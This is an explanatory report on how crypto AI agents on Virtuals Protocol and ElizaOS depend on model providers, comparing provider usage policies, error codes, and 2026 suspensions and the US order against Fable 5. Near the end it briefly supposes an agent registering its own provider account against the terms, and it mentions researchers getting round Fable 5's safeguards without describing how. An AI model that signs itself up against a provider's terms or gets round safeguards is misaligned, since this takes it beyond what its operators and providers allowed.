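The agent can also top up its balance directly. Virtuals Protocol's *acp-cli* instructions include a command that sends between 1 and 1,000 USDC, plus a processing fee, from the agent's wallet to a wallet belonging to ACP. Virtuals then credits the agent's compute account.

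A compute top-up is an ordinary transfer, and the blockchain doesn't make Virtuals deliver anything in return. In an ACP job, by contrast, the smart contract holds the buyer's money until the evaluator approves the work or the buyer gets a refund. If Virtuals disabled the key the day after a top-up, the agent might have money in its wallet and a positive compute balance but no access to a model. Small, frequent top-ups limit how much of the agent's money is at risk.

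Agent Compute removes the need for a person's credit card, but the supplier can still refuse to serve the agent. Forkast describes agents on EconomyOS as independent economic entities that can manage their own capital and identity, but a person must first log in through a web browser to set up the command-line program, and someone must approve the agent's signer. After that, according to Virtuals Protocol's *EconomyOS integration guide*, the agent can pay for inference without asking for approval each time. If the agent empties its wallet through bad trades, it can no longer pay for the model it uses to trade.

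Agent Compute accepts requests in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so developers can connect existing code with few changes. As with ElizaOS's OpenAI plugin, the request format doesn't show which company runs the model.

Neither Privy's guide nor 小白's article names the models Virtuals offers, the companies that run them or the grounds on which Virtuals can suspend a customer. If Virtuals runs open-weight models on its own hardware, only Virtuals can cut off an agent's access to them. If it resells Claude, Anthropic can too, and could presumably cut off every agent behind Virtuals' account at once, as with Eliza Cloud.

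Virtuals has less control over the wallet than over the compute account. The EconomyOS guide describes the wallet as non-custodial, meaning the agent's creator controls it and Virtuals can't withdraw funds or change who may sign. Transactions from the command-line program must still comply with settings on Virtuals' servers. An older setting, which Virtuals is phasing out, allows payments only to Virtuals' own contracts by default. A newer one limits the agent to a list of approved addresses.

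Those settings could prevent an agent from paying a new supplier. If Virtuals suspended an agent's compute account, the agent could try to buy inference elsewhere with the USDC in its wallet. The transaction would fail with a generic "Bad Request" error if the new seller's address weren't on the approved list. The command-line program can't read or change the list, so a person would have to add the address through Virtuals' dashboard. The creator can also access the wallet through Privy, which may be another way to move the money.

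### Agents that run in other tools

An agent can trade on ACP without getting model output from Virtuals. Virtuals recommends its command-line program for agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An earlier version, *openclaw-acp*, worked with Claude, the code editor Cursor and the open-source agent OpenClaw. The program takes text commands and returns structured data, so other tools that can run terminal commands, such as OpenAI's Codex or Nous Research's Hermes Agent, could presumably use it too.

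To sell logos from Claude Code, the developer starts a listener, which writes marketplace events to a file. Claude Code reads new events about every five seconds. Each event lists the actions available at that point, such as setting a price or submitting work. The model reads the buyer's request, selects an action and runs the matching command, which the signer on the developer's machine authorises.

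Virtuals Protocol tells sellers not to replace the model with a simple script, because the seller has to read each request and produce something that fits it. If Anthropic closed the developer's account, the listener could keep recording orders, but Claude would no longer make the logos, and Virtuals couldn't restore the account. The agent would still have its wallet, its ACP identity and the signer on the developer's machine, so another tool on that machine could use them with a different model.

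In this arrangement, Virtuals can block access to its marketplace but not to the model. According to Base's *Virtuals Plugin*, a guide to connecting an assistant to both Base and Virtuals, every Virtuals operation goes through Virtuals' servers and requires a session token, which must be refreshed about every hour. If Virtuals refused to issue a token, Claude Code would keep working but couldn't manage its Virtuals agent through the plugin. A seller might still be able to submit work directly to the escrow contract, because the contract checks the seller's address and not which software sent the transaction. The seller would have to find out about the job and get the transaction to the blockchain without Virtuals' help.

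Agents that hire other agents also depend on their suppliers' models. Virtuals instructs agents to prefer hiring a specialist for work that another agent could do better, and to do the work themselves only if they find nobody suitable. A buyer running on Claude might find logo designers through Google's search, hire one that runs on an OpenAI model, and have Gemini judge the result. That $5 job would depend on three AI companies, though the buyer would have an account with only one.

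The buyer may not know about the other two. Virtuals' sample search result shows the seller's rating, prices and wallet address but not the model it uses. Hiring several designers might not protect the buyer from a cut-off, because they might all use the same model provider.

### Who can cut off each arrangement

Operators can stop their own agents in every arrangement. The table lists the outside companies that can stop the model from answering, including those that may be involved depending on details missing from Virtuals' guides.

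| Arrangement | Who can stop the model's answers | What a cut-off would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that uses GAME | Virtuals, and any company that hosts GAME's models | Agents on one GAME key, or all GAME agents if the service closes |
| Butler | Google or Virtuals | Everyone who uses Butler |
| ACP evaluator on Gemini 3 Flash | Google or the evaluator's operator | Jobs that name this evaluator |
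| Agent that uses Agent Compute | Virtuals, and any company from which it buys inference | One customer's agents, or all agents using a model that Virtuals can no longer buy |
| Agent in Claude Code or a similar tool | The model provider or gateway that the developer uses | Agents on that account; Virtuals can separately block their access to its marketplace services |

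## What provider rules say about crypto agents

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the gateway OpenRouter do not ban crypto agents as such in their published customer rules. They ban particular conduct, such as fraud, and some restrict automated financial decisions and advice. An agent that trades or promotes tokens can easily come under those rules.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes closest to addressing crypto agents. It doesn't exclude any industry, and it refers to cryptocurrency only once, as "digital assets" in a rule on investment advice. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) don't mention crypto. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow customers to pay in cryptocurrency, as long as it isn't the proceeds of a crime.

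Two of these policies took effect in recent weeks, Anthropic's on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's on 20 November, according to ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. Google last changed its policy on 17 December 2024.

A separate contract makes each policy binding and sets out when the company can suspend a customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are dated 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI replaced its May 2025 services agreement on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). OpenRouter replaced its terms of 6 May 2026 with a version dated 31 August, according to ConductAtlas. The older OpenAI and OpenRouter contracts are a guide to the current ones, but individual clauses may have changed.

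### Who the customer is

The contract is with whoever opened the account. Anthropic's customer is the person who accepts the terms or the organisation that person represents, and the person needs legal authority to act for the organisation. A token is neither a person nor an organisation, so it can't be the customer. The agent normally can't be the customer either, even though it sends every request. OpenRouter sets a minimum age for customers, which makes sense only for people. ConductAtlas reports that OpenRouter has raised the minimum from 13 to 18.

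Some agents are controlled by a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote on decisions with tokens. If the DAO has registered a company, that company can hold the account. If it hasn't, the member who signed up is probably the customer and personally liable for the bill, even if token holders voted for the agent's strategy. The other token holders have no contract with the provider, so they would have no contractual right to contest a suspension.

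An account doesn't automatically pass to an agent's new owner. Anthropic requires written consent before a customer transfers the contract, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement banned buying, selling or transferring API keys. Someone who buys an agent, along with its wallet and character file, should therefore open a new account and replace the key.

The usage policies apply to more people than the contracts do. Anthropic's policy covers anyone who submits inputs to its models, which would include a stranger who messages an agent on social media. But Anthropic and OpenAI both hold customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including what the stranger does, and Anthropic can suspend a customer because one of that customer's users broke the rules. Anthropic also holds operators responsible for what their agents do through connected systems, which presumably include wallets.

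OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a similar rule for OpenAI's own agent features, some of which it calls "dots". Users are responsible for an agent's purchases and must supervise it as closely as the task warrants. An ElizaOS agent that calls OpenAI's API is the customer's own application, so the operator's responsibility for it comes from the services agreement instead.

### How duties pass from provider to operator

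If an operator uses an Anthropic API key in ElizaOS, Anthropic's contract is with the operator, not with the ElizaOS developers, who only supply the software.

A gateway such as OpenRouter adds its own rules. Its customers must follow OpenRouter's terms and those of every model they use, and make their own customers do the same. OpenRouter names the model providers as intended beneficiaries of these clauses, which generally means the providers can enforce them directly.

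Suppose 200 people use an investment assistant that runs on Claude through OpenRouter, and one of them gets it to write scam messages. Anthropic can ask OpenRouter to cut off the assistant's operator. If OpenRouter disables Claude for the operator's account, the other 199 users lose access to Claude too. OpenRouter then leaves the operator to resolve the matter with Anthropic, where it may not have an account. The assistant could switch to another company's model through OpenRouter, unless OpenRouter closed the whole account.

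OpenAI requires prior approval for gateways, which are services that let third parties access its models directly. This rule took effect on 20 November, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). Eliza Cloud, which offers OpenAI's models, appears to need approval, and Virtuals' Agent Compute would too if it resells them. OpenAI's policy doesn't name approved services. An application that only uses a model to power its own features is exempt, so an agent that designs logos with an OpenAI model and sells them on Virtuals doesn't need approval.

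Anthropic allows resale only with its express approval. OpenRouter bans its customers from reselling API access, so a small gateway can't buy model access there to resell. Google may have relaxed its position. In May 2024, its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred developers from using Gemini to power another API, but the same passage in the 2025 version doesn't include that ban.

### Trading, advice and human review

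Of the four companies, Anthropic has the most detailed rule on financial advice. It applies to personalised recommendations to buy, sell or hold specific investment products, or to divide money among them. A qualified person must review each recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer must have relevant training or experience, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The individual must also be told that AI helped produce the recommendation, but the disclosure doesn't have to name the model.

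Anthropic exempts using Claude to explain how investing works, carry out a decision that a person has already made, or do research that isn't itself the final recommendation. It also exempts business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. In an earlier policy update, Anthropic limited the review requirement to output that reaches consumers, but the current policy applies it to anyone who uses Claude to make one of these recommendations.

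OpenAI bans tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also bans automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including "financial activities and credit". The second ban covers transactions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests, but OpenAI sets no dollar threshold. OpenAI also bans real-money gambling. That might rule out agents that bet on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, but the policy doesn't define gambling.

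Google's narrower rule requires human supervision of automated financial decisions only if they have a material detrimental effect on individual rights. Denying someone a loan might qualify, but a bad token swap with the operator's own money probably wouldn't. None of the companies requires a person to approve everything an agent does.

### Fraud, undisclosed bots, countries and identity

All four companies ban fraud and illegal activity, but none mentions market manipulation by name. One common form is wash trading, in which a trader buys from itself to make a token look popular. An agent that did this would probably break the rules on fraud if it misled buyers, and the rules on illegal activity wherever wash trading that token is a crime.

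The companies differ more on other subjects:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed bots | Agents that talk directly to outside users must disclose that they are AI | No general duty to disclose; bans deceit, spam and impersonation | No general duty to disclose; bans deceptive claims that a human alone made the content | No rule on disclosure; bans impersonation |
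| Countries | Supported regions only, subject to US sanctions | Usage policies are silent | Available regions only | Each model provider's restrictions apply |
| Identity checks | Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity | Account details must be accurate; usage policies are silent on checks | Prohibited Use Policy is silent | Account details must be accurate; customers must supply information on reasonable request |

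Anthropic bans using Claude to get around other platforms' terms. If a social network requires bots to carry a label, an operator who leaves it off therefore risks losing both their account on the network and their Anthropic account.

The country rules are hard to follow for a DAO with members around the world. Even if the account holder is in a supported country, Anthropic bans customers from giving end users access in violation of its regional policy. The server's location may matter too, because OpenRouter tries to tell model providers which country each request comes from, though it warns that it sometimes gets this wrong. An operator in a supported country could presumably have requests refused because the agent runs on a rented server in another country. Anthropic and OpenRouter both ban using false identities or extra accounts to get around their restrictions.

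### Four examples

Suppose a user holds $10,000 of the cryptocurrency ether, and a portfolio assistant built on Claude suggests moving $4,000 of it into USDC. Anthropic's finance clause requires a qualified person to review the suggestion before the user sees it. An assistant that sends such suggestions straight to users breaks the rule, even if it openly identifies itself as an AI and the suggestions are good.

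With an OpenAI model, the answer is uncertain because the clause on licensed advice applies only if the law requires a licence for this kind of crypto advice. Google has no comparable rule on advice, but it bans misleading claims of financial expertise that are meant to deceive. Anthropic wouldn't require a review if the user had already decided to make the swap and told the assistant to do it.

A bot that trades its operator's own funds is harder to classify. Nobody else receives advice, so OpenAI's rule on licensed advice doesn't apply. Anthropic's finance clause might apply, because it covers recommendations that someone uses to implement a decision. A model that outputs "buy ether" just before a purchase seems to fit that description. But Anthropic wrote the requirement to protect individuals, and a company trading its own money can probably rely on the exemption for business operations.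 A private person who lets Claude trade their savings is both the operator and the individual at risk, and the policy doesn't clearly cover this case.

Under OpenAI's rules, this case depends on the clause about high-stakes actions. A bot trading $50 is unlikely to materially affect anyone's interests, but one trading someone's life savings might. Google's clause probably wouldn't apply, since losing one's own money in a trade isn't obviously a loss of rights.

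The case for review is stronger when an agent trades other people's money. DX Research Group's agents traded their users' money. If the agents had used Claude, Anthropic would probably have required a qualified person to review the trades. The agents took about 14,000 actions a day on the blockchain. At one minute each, reviewing them all would have taken about 30 people working eight hours a day.

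Whether a persona may promote its own token on X depends on the rules against deception. None of the four companies' rules bans advertising a token. An account that says it is an AI, describes the token accurately and discloses that its operator owns some is probably allowed. Running 30 accounts that pose as independent fans would break Anthropic's ban on fake personas, and would probably also break OpenAI's bans on deceit and spam and Google's on deceptive actions. Anthropic also bans building tools for such campaigns, so a developer who used Claude to write the software could lose access without posting anything.

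The rules are less clear for a cartoon character that never mentions being an AI. Anthropic requires disclosure at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface, but a public reply on X doesn't quite fit either. A label on the character's profile would probably be enough. Under OpenAI's or Google's rules, saying nothing would be a breach only if it amounted to deception. It is also unclear whether the operator must disclose its own holdings of the token. Anthropic bans hiding who sponsors messages "intended to influence public opinion", but that ban may not cover an advertisement for a token.

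The last example is an agent with no identifiable operator. Most such agents do have an operator, but the public doesn't know who it is. None of the four companies requires operators to publish their names. The outcome depends on whether the account holder can meet the provider's identity requirements. Anthropic can ask for help verifying who the customer is and how it uses Claude, and OpenRouter can suspend a customer who doesn't supply requested information. An operator who is anonymous on X can answer those questions privately, but one who has abandoned the agent won't answer them, even if the agent's wallet is still paying for inference.

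An agent might also try to become a customer on its own. It could pay OpenRouter in cryptocurrency, up to $25,000 per purchase, but somebody still has to register the account and accept the terms. Anthropic bans automation in account creation, so an agent that signed itself up there would break the rules, and it is uncertain who, if anyone, the contract would bind. Neither company has a clause for customers that are software.

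### Suspension, notice and appeal

The notice periods for ending a contract look generous. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end one without cause, and a customer in material breach normally has 30 days to fix the problem. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also allows 30 days to fix a breach.

But a suspension can come much faster, and it also stops the agent's requests. Anthropic can suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking the usage policy. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but the notice need not come in advance. Anthropic can also suspend a customer who has done nothing wrong, for instance if Anthropic's services are attacked or serving that customer would become much more expensive.

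OpenAI promised in May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to warn customers before a suspension, but it could skip the warning where reasonably necessary. If a single user with a separate account caused the problem, OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend that user. It also promised reasonable efforts to restore access promptly after the customer resolved the problem.

OpenRouter has the broadest power, since it can close an account at any time, for any reason or none, without notice. According to ConductAtlas, a later version of its terms also lets it revoke individual API credentials when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or other people. Google's Prohibited Use Policy does not cover suspension, notice or appeal.

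OpenRouter keeps unused credits if it closes an account because the customer broke the rules, and otherwise refunds them within 30 days. But under another clause, cryptocurrency payments are never refundable, so an operator who prepaid in crypto might lose unused credits without breaking any rules.

OpenAI lets customers appeal if they think it has enforced its policy by mistake. Anthropic's commercial terms have no appeal process, only a general dispute procedure. The two sides negotiate for 45 days before either can go to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case. An agent that normally queries its model 12 times an hour would miss about 13,000 decisions if it lost access for those 45 days.

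The operator also bears any trading losses during a suspension, since Anthropic and OpenRouter both disclaim liability for what it costs the customer. If an agent's tokens lost $50,000 in value while the account was suspended, the operator couldn't expect either company to pay for the loss.

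## How providers cut off access, and what happened in 2026

An agent can lose its model even if its operator keeps the account. A provider can refuse one request, limit how many a customer sends, revoke a single key, or stop offering a model to anyone. A government can also order a provider to cut off access. Several of these happened in 2026, some by mistake. The widest cut-off left all users of one new model without access to it for nearly three weeks.

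### Seven levels of cut-off

The table lists the levels roughly from narrowest to widest. When a request fails, the provider's server normally returns a three-digit error code and a short message, and the agent's software determines what happens next. The error codes come from the lists Anthropic and OpenAI publish for developers, as they stood in August 2026.

| Level | Usual trigger | What the agent receives | Who else it affects |
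|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request | A safety system flags the request, or the model declines it | A refusal, or an answer from another model | Nobody |
| Rate limit | Too many requests, or too much spending | 429 | Every agent in the same organisation |
| Revoked key | A leaked key, a suspected breach of the rules, or the operator's own choice | 401 | Every agent that uses the key |
| Suspended organisation | A suspected breach of the rules | Probably 401, since neither company lists a separate code | Every key and staff account in the organisation |
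| Blocked tool | Cost, capacity or a change of policy | Depends on the tool | Everyone who uses the tool in the blocked way |
| Withdrawn model | Retirement, or a safety or legal problem | Normally 404 | Everyone who uses the model |
| Government order | National security or other legal grounds | The same code as for a withdrawn model | Everyone the order covers, and possibly others |

A refused request can be hard to notice, because the agent may still get an answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how this works for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each interaction for harmful cybersecurity work. If they block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

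Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. An agent that asks whether to buy ether is unlikely to trigger them, but one that checks a smart contract for security flaws before depositing money might, since an attacker would look for the same flaws. If it did, the agent would then be acting on the advice of a model its operator may never have tested.

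Rate limits apply to an organisation, the account that holds an operator's keys. If 50 agents share an organisation and one gets stuck in a loop, it can use up the limit for the other 49. Both companies' code libraries wait and try again, twice by default in Anthropic's case, so a brief limit may delay an agent by only a few seconds.

But the same code, 429, also covers problems that a short wait won't fix. OpenAI returns it when a customer's prepaid credit runs out, and Anthropic returns it when a customer reaches a monthly spending cap. OpenAI adds a label such as `credit_balance_exhausted`, but an agent whose code reads only the number could keep retrying until somebody paid the bill.

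Error codes can also be wrong. For just over two hours on the night of 2 June, OpenAI's servers rejected requests to Codex, its coding agent, with code 429, which indicates a rate limit. The real problem was a fault at OpenAI, and the company later acknowledged that those responses were incorrect (OpenAI, 2026). Slowing down is the right response to a real rate limit, but it would not have fixed this fault.

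A revoked key, a mistyped key and an organisation that OpenAI has deleted all produce error code 401. If the account is still open, the operator can usually create a new key in a few minutes. But the agent's code can't reliably distinguish a typo from the loss of the account, so the operator is more likely to learn of a suspension from an email or the login page. If nobody reads the email, the agent could fail for days before anyone knows why.

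A provider can block a tool only if it can recognise which software sent a request. It can then refuse that software's requests, or charge more for them, while still serving the same customer in other ways.

A request to a withdrawn model normally returns error code 404, which means the requested item doesn't exist. The account and key still work, so the operator may be able to restart the agent by switching to another model in the agent's settings.

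A government order has no code of its own because it reaches the agent through the provider. It differs from the other levels mainly in who can undo it. An operator can ask a provider to lift a suspension, but the provider can't lawfully restore a model that a government has ordered it to withdraw.

### What a provider can see

Prompts and answers pass through the provider's servers. A trading agent's prompts may contain its holdings, recent trades and instructions, so anyone who reads a few would probably understand what the agent does. Anthropic checks requests to Fable 5 as they arrive and later looks for patterns of misuse. It requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

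The provider also knows which account sent each request and which internet address it came from. OpenAI uses the address to reject requests from countries it doesn't serve, returning error code 403. Billing details may identify the person who pays. By April 2026, Anthropic had begun introducing identity checks for a few uses of Claude, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026).

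Traffic patterns can also reveal an agent, though volume alone may not. A person might send dozens or even hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can send thousands, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). A trading agent that consults its model 12 times an hour sends only 288 prompts a day, which is within the human range, but a person is much less likely to send them at regular intervals day and night.

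The provider can't see who owns the wallet. If the prompt includes the wallet's address, the provider can look up every trade the wallet has made on the public ledger, but the ledger doesn't name the holder of the private key. The API account holder could be a developer who runs the agent for somebody else. The provider also doesn't see whether the operator's software accepted the model's answer and signed a trade, unless a later prompt mentions it.

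A provider also can't see the requests an agent sends to other providers. If an agent uses Claude to analyse markets and an OpenAI model to write its posts, each company sees only the requests sent to its own model. If Anthropic banned the agent, it would see the requests stop but wouldn't know whether the agent had shut down or switched to another company's model.

Providers can find it hard to establish even basic facts about account holders. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June to block foreigners from using two models, the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it disabled both models for everyone.

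### How gateways change the picture

A gateway makes an agent somewhat harder to identify, because the model provider may see only one large customer, as with Eliza Cloud. The payment details belong to the gateway, and the internet address on each request may too. Anthropic can still read the prompts, so an agent that always includes its own name and wallet address in them would be fairly easy to find. Some gateways also pass on extra information. OpenRouter, for example, passes on the country a request came from.

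After finding the agent, Anthropic could ask the gateway to remove it. If the gateway refused, or couldn't work out which customer was responsible, Anthropic could close the gateway's account, which would also cut off every other agent behind it.

None of the main cut-offs of 2026 was such a closure. The nearest example came on 12 June, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Vercel suspended the model for all users of its AI Gateway, which ElizaOS supports, and said it didn't know whether access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. The example is only partial because Anthropic's direct customers also lost the model.

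Customers of an intermediary may also wait longer for access to return. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it gave 1 July as the date for its own services, but promised only to restore access on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

### Anthropic's restrictions and suspensions in April

In its first large cut-off of 2026, Anthropic announced on Friday 3 April that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover third-party agent tools such as OpenClaw, whose agents can run around the clock. The block took effect that weekend. An early version of Virtuals' marketplace program worked with OpenClaw agents, so the restriction could have affected some agents that sell services on a blockchain.

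Anthropic gave capacity as the reason. Subscribers paid a flat $20 to $200 a month, but some used hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of computing through OpenClaw, according to VentureBeat (2026). Anthropic's own tools save computing by reusing text the model has already processed. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, said outside tools often bypassed this system.

Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that OpenClaw users could keep using Claude if they paid by usage, either through the API or on top of their subscription. Agents with their own API keys would have been unaffected, but those on a $20 subscription could continue only if their operators were willing to pay much more.

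In mid-May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would cover outside tools again from 15 June, about ten weeks after the block. Subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, charged at API prices, and any unused part would expire. An agent that calls its model 12 times an hour makes 8,640 requests in a 30-day month, so a $20 credit allows about 0.23 cents per request. That probably isn't enough for a large model with a long prompt each time.

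On 10 April, a week after the announcement, Anthropic suspended the Claude account of Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI. The email he received cited "suspicious signals" and a violation of the usage policy, according to Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours*. Steinberger posted a picture of the email on X and had his account back within hours.

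Anthropic didn't explain the suspension publicly. Steinberger thought the cause was his work on an OpenClaw feature that ran Claude through Anthropic's command-line program. He said Cherny had told him that a faulty classifier was blocking the feature. If his account is right, Anthropic suspended him while he was trying to work around its own mistake, but there is no other evidence for this.

Eight days later, on 18 April, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine fintech company that offers international transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. Staff lost access to their conversation histories and to the connections they had set up between Claude and other software. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X that Belo had received no explanation and could appeal only through a Google form.

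Anthropic's notice said that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" of policy violations and that its staff had reviewed them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. The notice didn't name the rule Belo had supposedly broken. Mint reported that Anthropic restored the accounts and apologised more than 15 hours after Molina's first post. Molina said the suspension had apparently been a false positive.

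Human review doesn't seem to have prevented the mistake. Either the reviewers agreed with a wrong result, or the review was too quick to catch it. The suspension applied to the whole organisation, so 60 people lost access at once, and it is unclear whether any of them had done anything unusual.

The Belo accounts belonged to staff, and neither news report mentions API keys or any disruption for Belo's app users. A 15-hour suspension like Belo's would still be serious for a trading agent. One that consults its model 12 times an hour would miss 180 decisions.

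Both Steinberger and Molina complained publicly before Anthropic restored their access, and Molina thanked Twitter for the result. The complaints may have sped up the process. The operator of an obscure agent might have to rely on the form alone, and there is no public data on how long an ordinary appeal takes.

### OpenAI's mistakes in June

OpenAI's best-documented mistake began on 5 June 2026, when it incorrectly suspended some accounts. The company started investigating login problems at 13:26 UTC and announced the error about two hours later. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status updates, gives the rest of the timeline.

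At 16:09, OpenAI said all affected services had recovered. At 19:09 it was still dealing with lost subscriptions and credits, and at 21:19 it was finding more users it had missed. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, 16 hours and 50 minutes after the incident began. Some users probably got back in after two or three hours, while others may have waited for most of the incident. OpenAI attributed the suspensions to "an issue" and didn't publish the number of accounts suspended.

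The list of affected services included logins and several versions of Codex, but not OpenAI's general API, so an ElizaOS agent with an OpenAI key may have kept running. But if the operator's account was among those suspended, the operator might have been unable to log in to replace a key or add credit. The agent could then have stopped when its balance ran out, even with a working key.

On 25 June, OpenAI made a smaller mistake of the same kind. It wrongly cancelled a small number of subscriptions, according to OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026), and took about ten hours to fix the problem. Customers pay for the API separately, so the mistake probably had little effect on agents that use the API.

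### The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity organisations. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic turned off both models for all customers the same day.

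The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but argued that the finding was minor. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities.

In Claude's apps, open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and new ones ran on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, according to 9to5Mac. API requests to Fable 5 failed rather than switching automatically to another model, and Anthropic told developers to update their software to use other Claude models. The programmer Simon Willison recorded a successful request to Fable 5 and then a 404 error, devtake reported.

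An on-chain agent that used Fable 5 through the API would therefore have stopped unless its operator had already set up a fallback or was available to change the model. This probably affected few agents, since the model was three days old. Agents that used Anthropic's other models were not affected.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. An agent that only retried its requests to Fable 5 until then would have missed more than 5,000 decisions.

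Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier. It blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. An operator who had tested an agent on Fable 5 before 12 June would have had reason to retest it.

This was the widest cut-off of the year. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. Operators who had broken no rules kept their accounts, so they had no suspension to appeal.

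The order named two models from one company, so other companies' models remained available. But the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Using the latest models from two American companies gives an operator some protection against a mistaken ban by one of them, but less against a government decision.

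### Ban totals and unverified reports

The mistakes that reach the news are a tiny share of all bans. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 17 times as many as in the same months of 2025. The comparison with the figures in Anthropic (2025) looks like this:

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
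| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |

The success rate for appeals nearly quadrupled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them, or people with stronger cases may have been appealing. The figures don't show which. They also don't show what share of all bans were mistaken, because only about 3% of the bans in 2026 led to an appeal. Many of the other accounts may have belonged to spammers who didn't bother to appeal, but some people with a good case probably didn't either.

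Anthropic doesn't separate free chat accounts from paying API customers in these totals. The risk to an on-chain agent with a paid account could therefore be far lower than one would infer from the overall figures. It could also be higher, because agents are automated and some handle other people's money.

In October, *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, described a wave of complaints about Claude bans during the autumn holiday. It connected the complaints with Anthropic's totals, but those stop at the end of June and can't confirm a wave in October. The article also asserted, without evidence, that most people who appealed were heavy users and developers.

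Reports about OpenAI in November are just as uncertain. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts*, users said that on 7 November the company closed free API accounts, shared team accounts and $200-a-month Pro subscriptions. Most said they received no email and found out when they tried to log in. EconoTimes called the reports unverified and did not say how many accounts were closed or why. If the reports are true, the free API closures are the most relevant to crypto agents, because a small agent might well run on a free account.

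### Cut-offs of crypto agents

There is no known public case of a model provider cutting off an identified on-chain agent, either in news coverage or in the threat reports where providers describe misuse they have stopped. The 2026 cases involved chat subscriptions, coding tools and a new general-purpose model. They matter to crypto agents because the agents share accounts and servers with these products.

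Providers may have cut off crypto agents without the public learning of it. The Belo and Steinberger suspensions became public because the people affected posted the notices. The operator of a trading agent has a good reason not to do so, since news of a suspension could lower the price of the agent's token. Threat reports are also selective and would be unlikely to include a routine ban for spam or unpaid bills.

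The blockchain wouldn't reveal much either. An agent that consults its model 12 times an hour would make roughly one transaction every two hours if it made as many transactions per model call as DX Research Group's agents. During a suspension as long as Belo's, it would miss about seven transactions, and an observer could easily mistake the gap for a quiet market or an agent that had run out of money.

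The known cases are better evidence of how quickly access can be lost. The order against Fable 5 arrived in the evening, and Anthropic disabled the model, which had a huge number of users, before the day was over. Providers took much longer to restore access, hours for the mistaken suspensions and weeks for the government order. An operator can therefore expect to lose access before having time to contest the decision.

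These cases are much weaker evidence about an operator who tries to get around a ban. Belo and Steinberger used their real names, complained openly and waited for Anthropic to let them back in. None of the cases involved someone prepared to return with a false identity or a stolen key. Anthropic's total of 11.4 million doesn't help here because it counts accounts rather than people, so someone who lost ten accounts would presumably be counted ten times.

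## What stops and what continues when model access ends

An agent that loses its model can't make new decisions, but whatever it has already started continues. Its tokens stay in its wallet, its exchange orders stay open, and its smart contracts keep accepting transactions. What happens next depends mostly on what the agent set up before the cut-off and whether a person steps in.

### Which parts need a model

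| Part of the agent | What continues without a model | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet balance | The money stays put, and more can arrive | Payments the model would have chosen |
| Signer | It can still authorise transactions | Requests for signatures, unless a person or a fixed script makes them |
| Token | Trading continues, and trading fees can still reach the wallet | Promotion by the agent |
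| Deployed smart contracts | They run whenever someone calls them | Calls the agent would have made |
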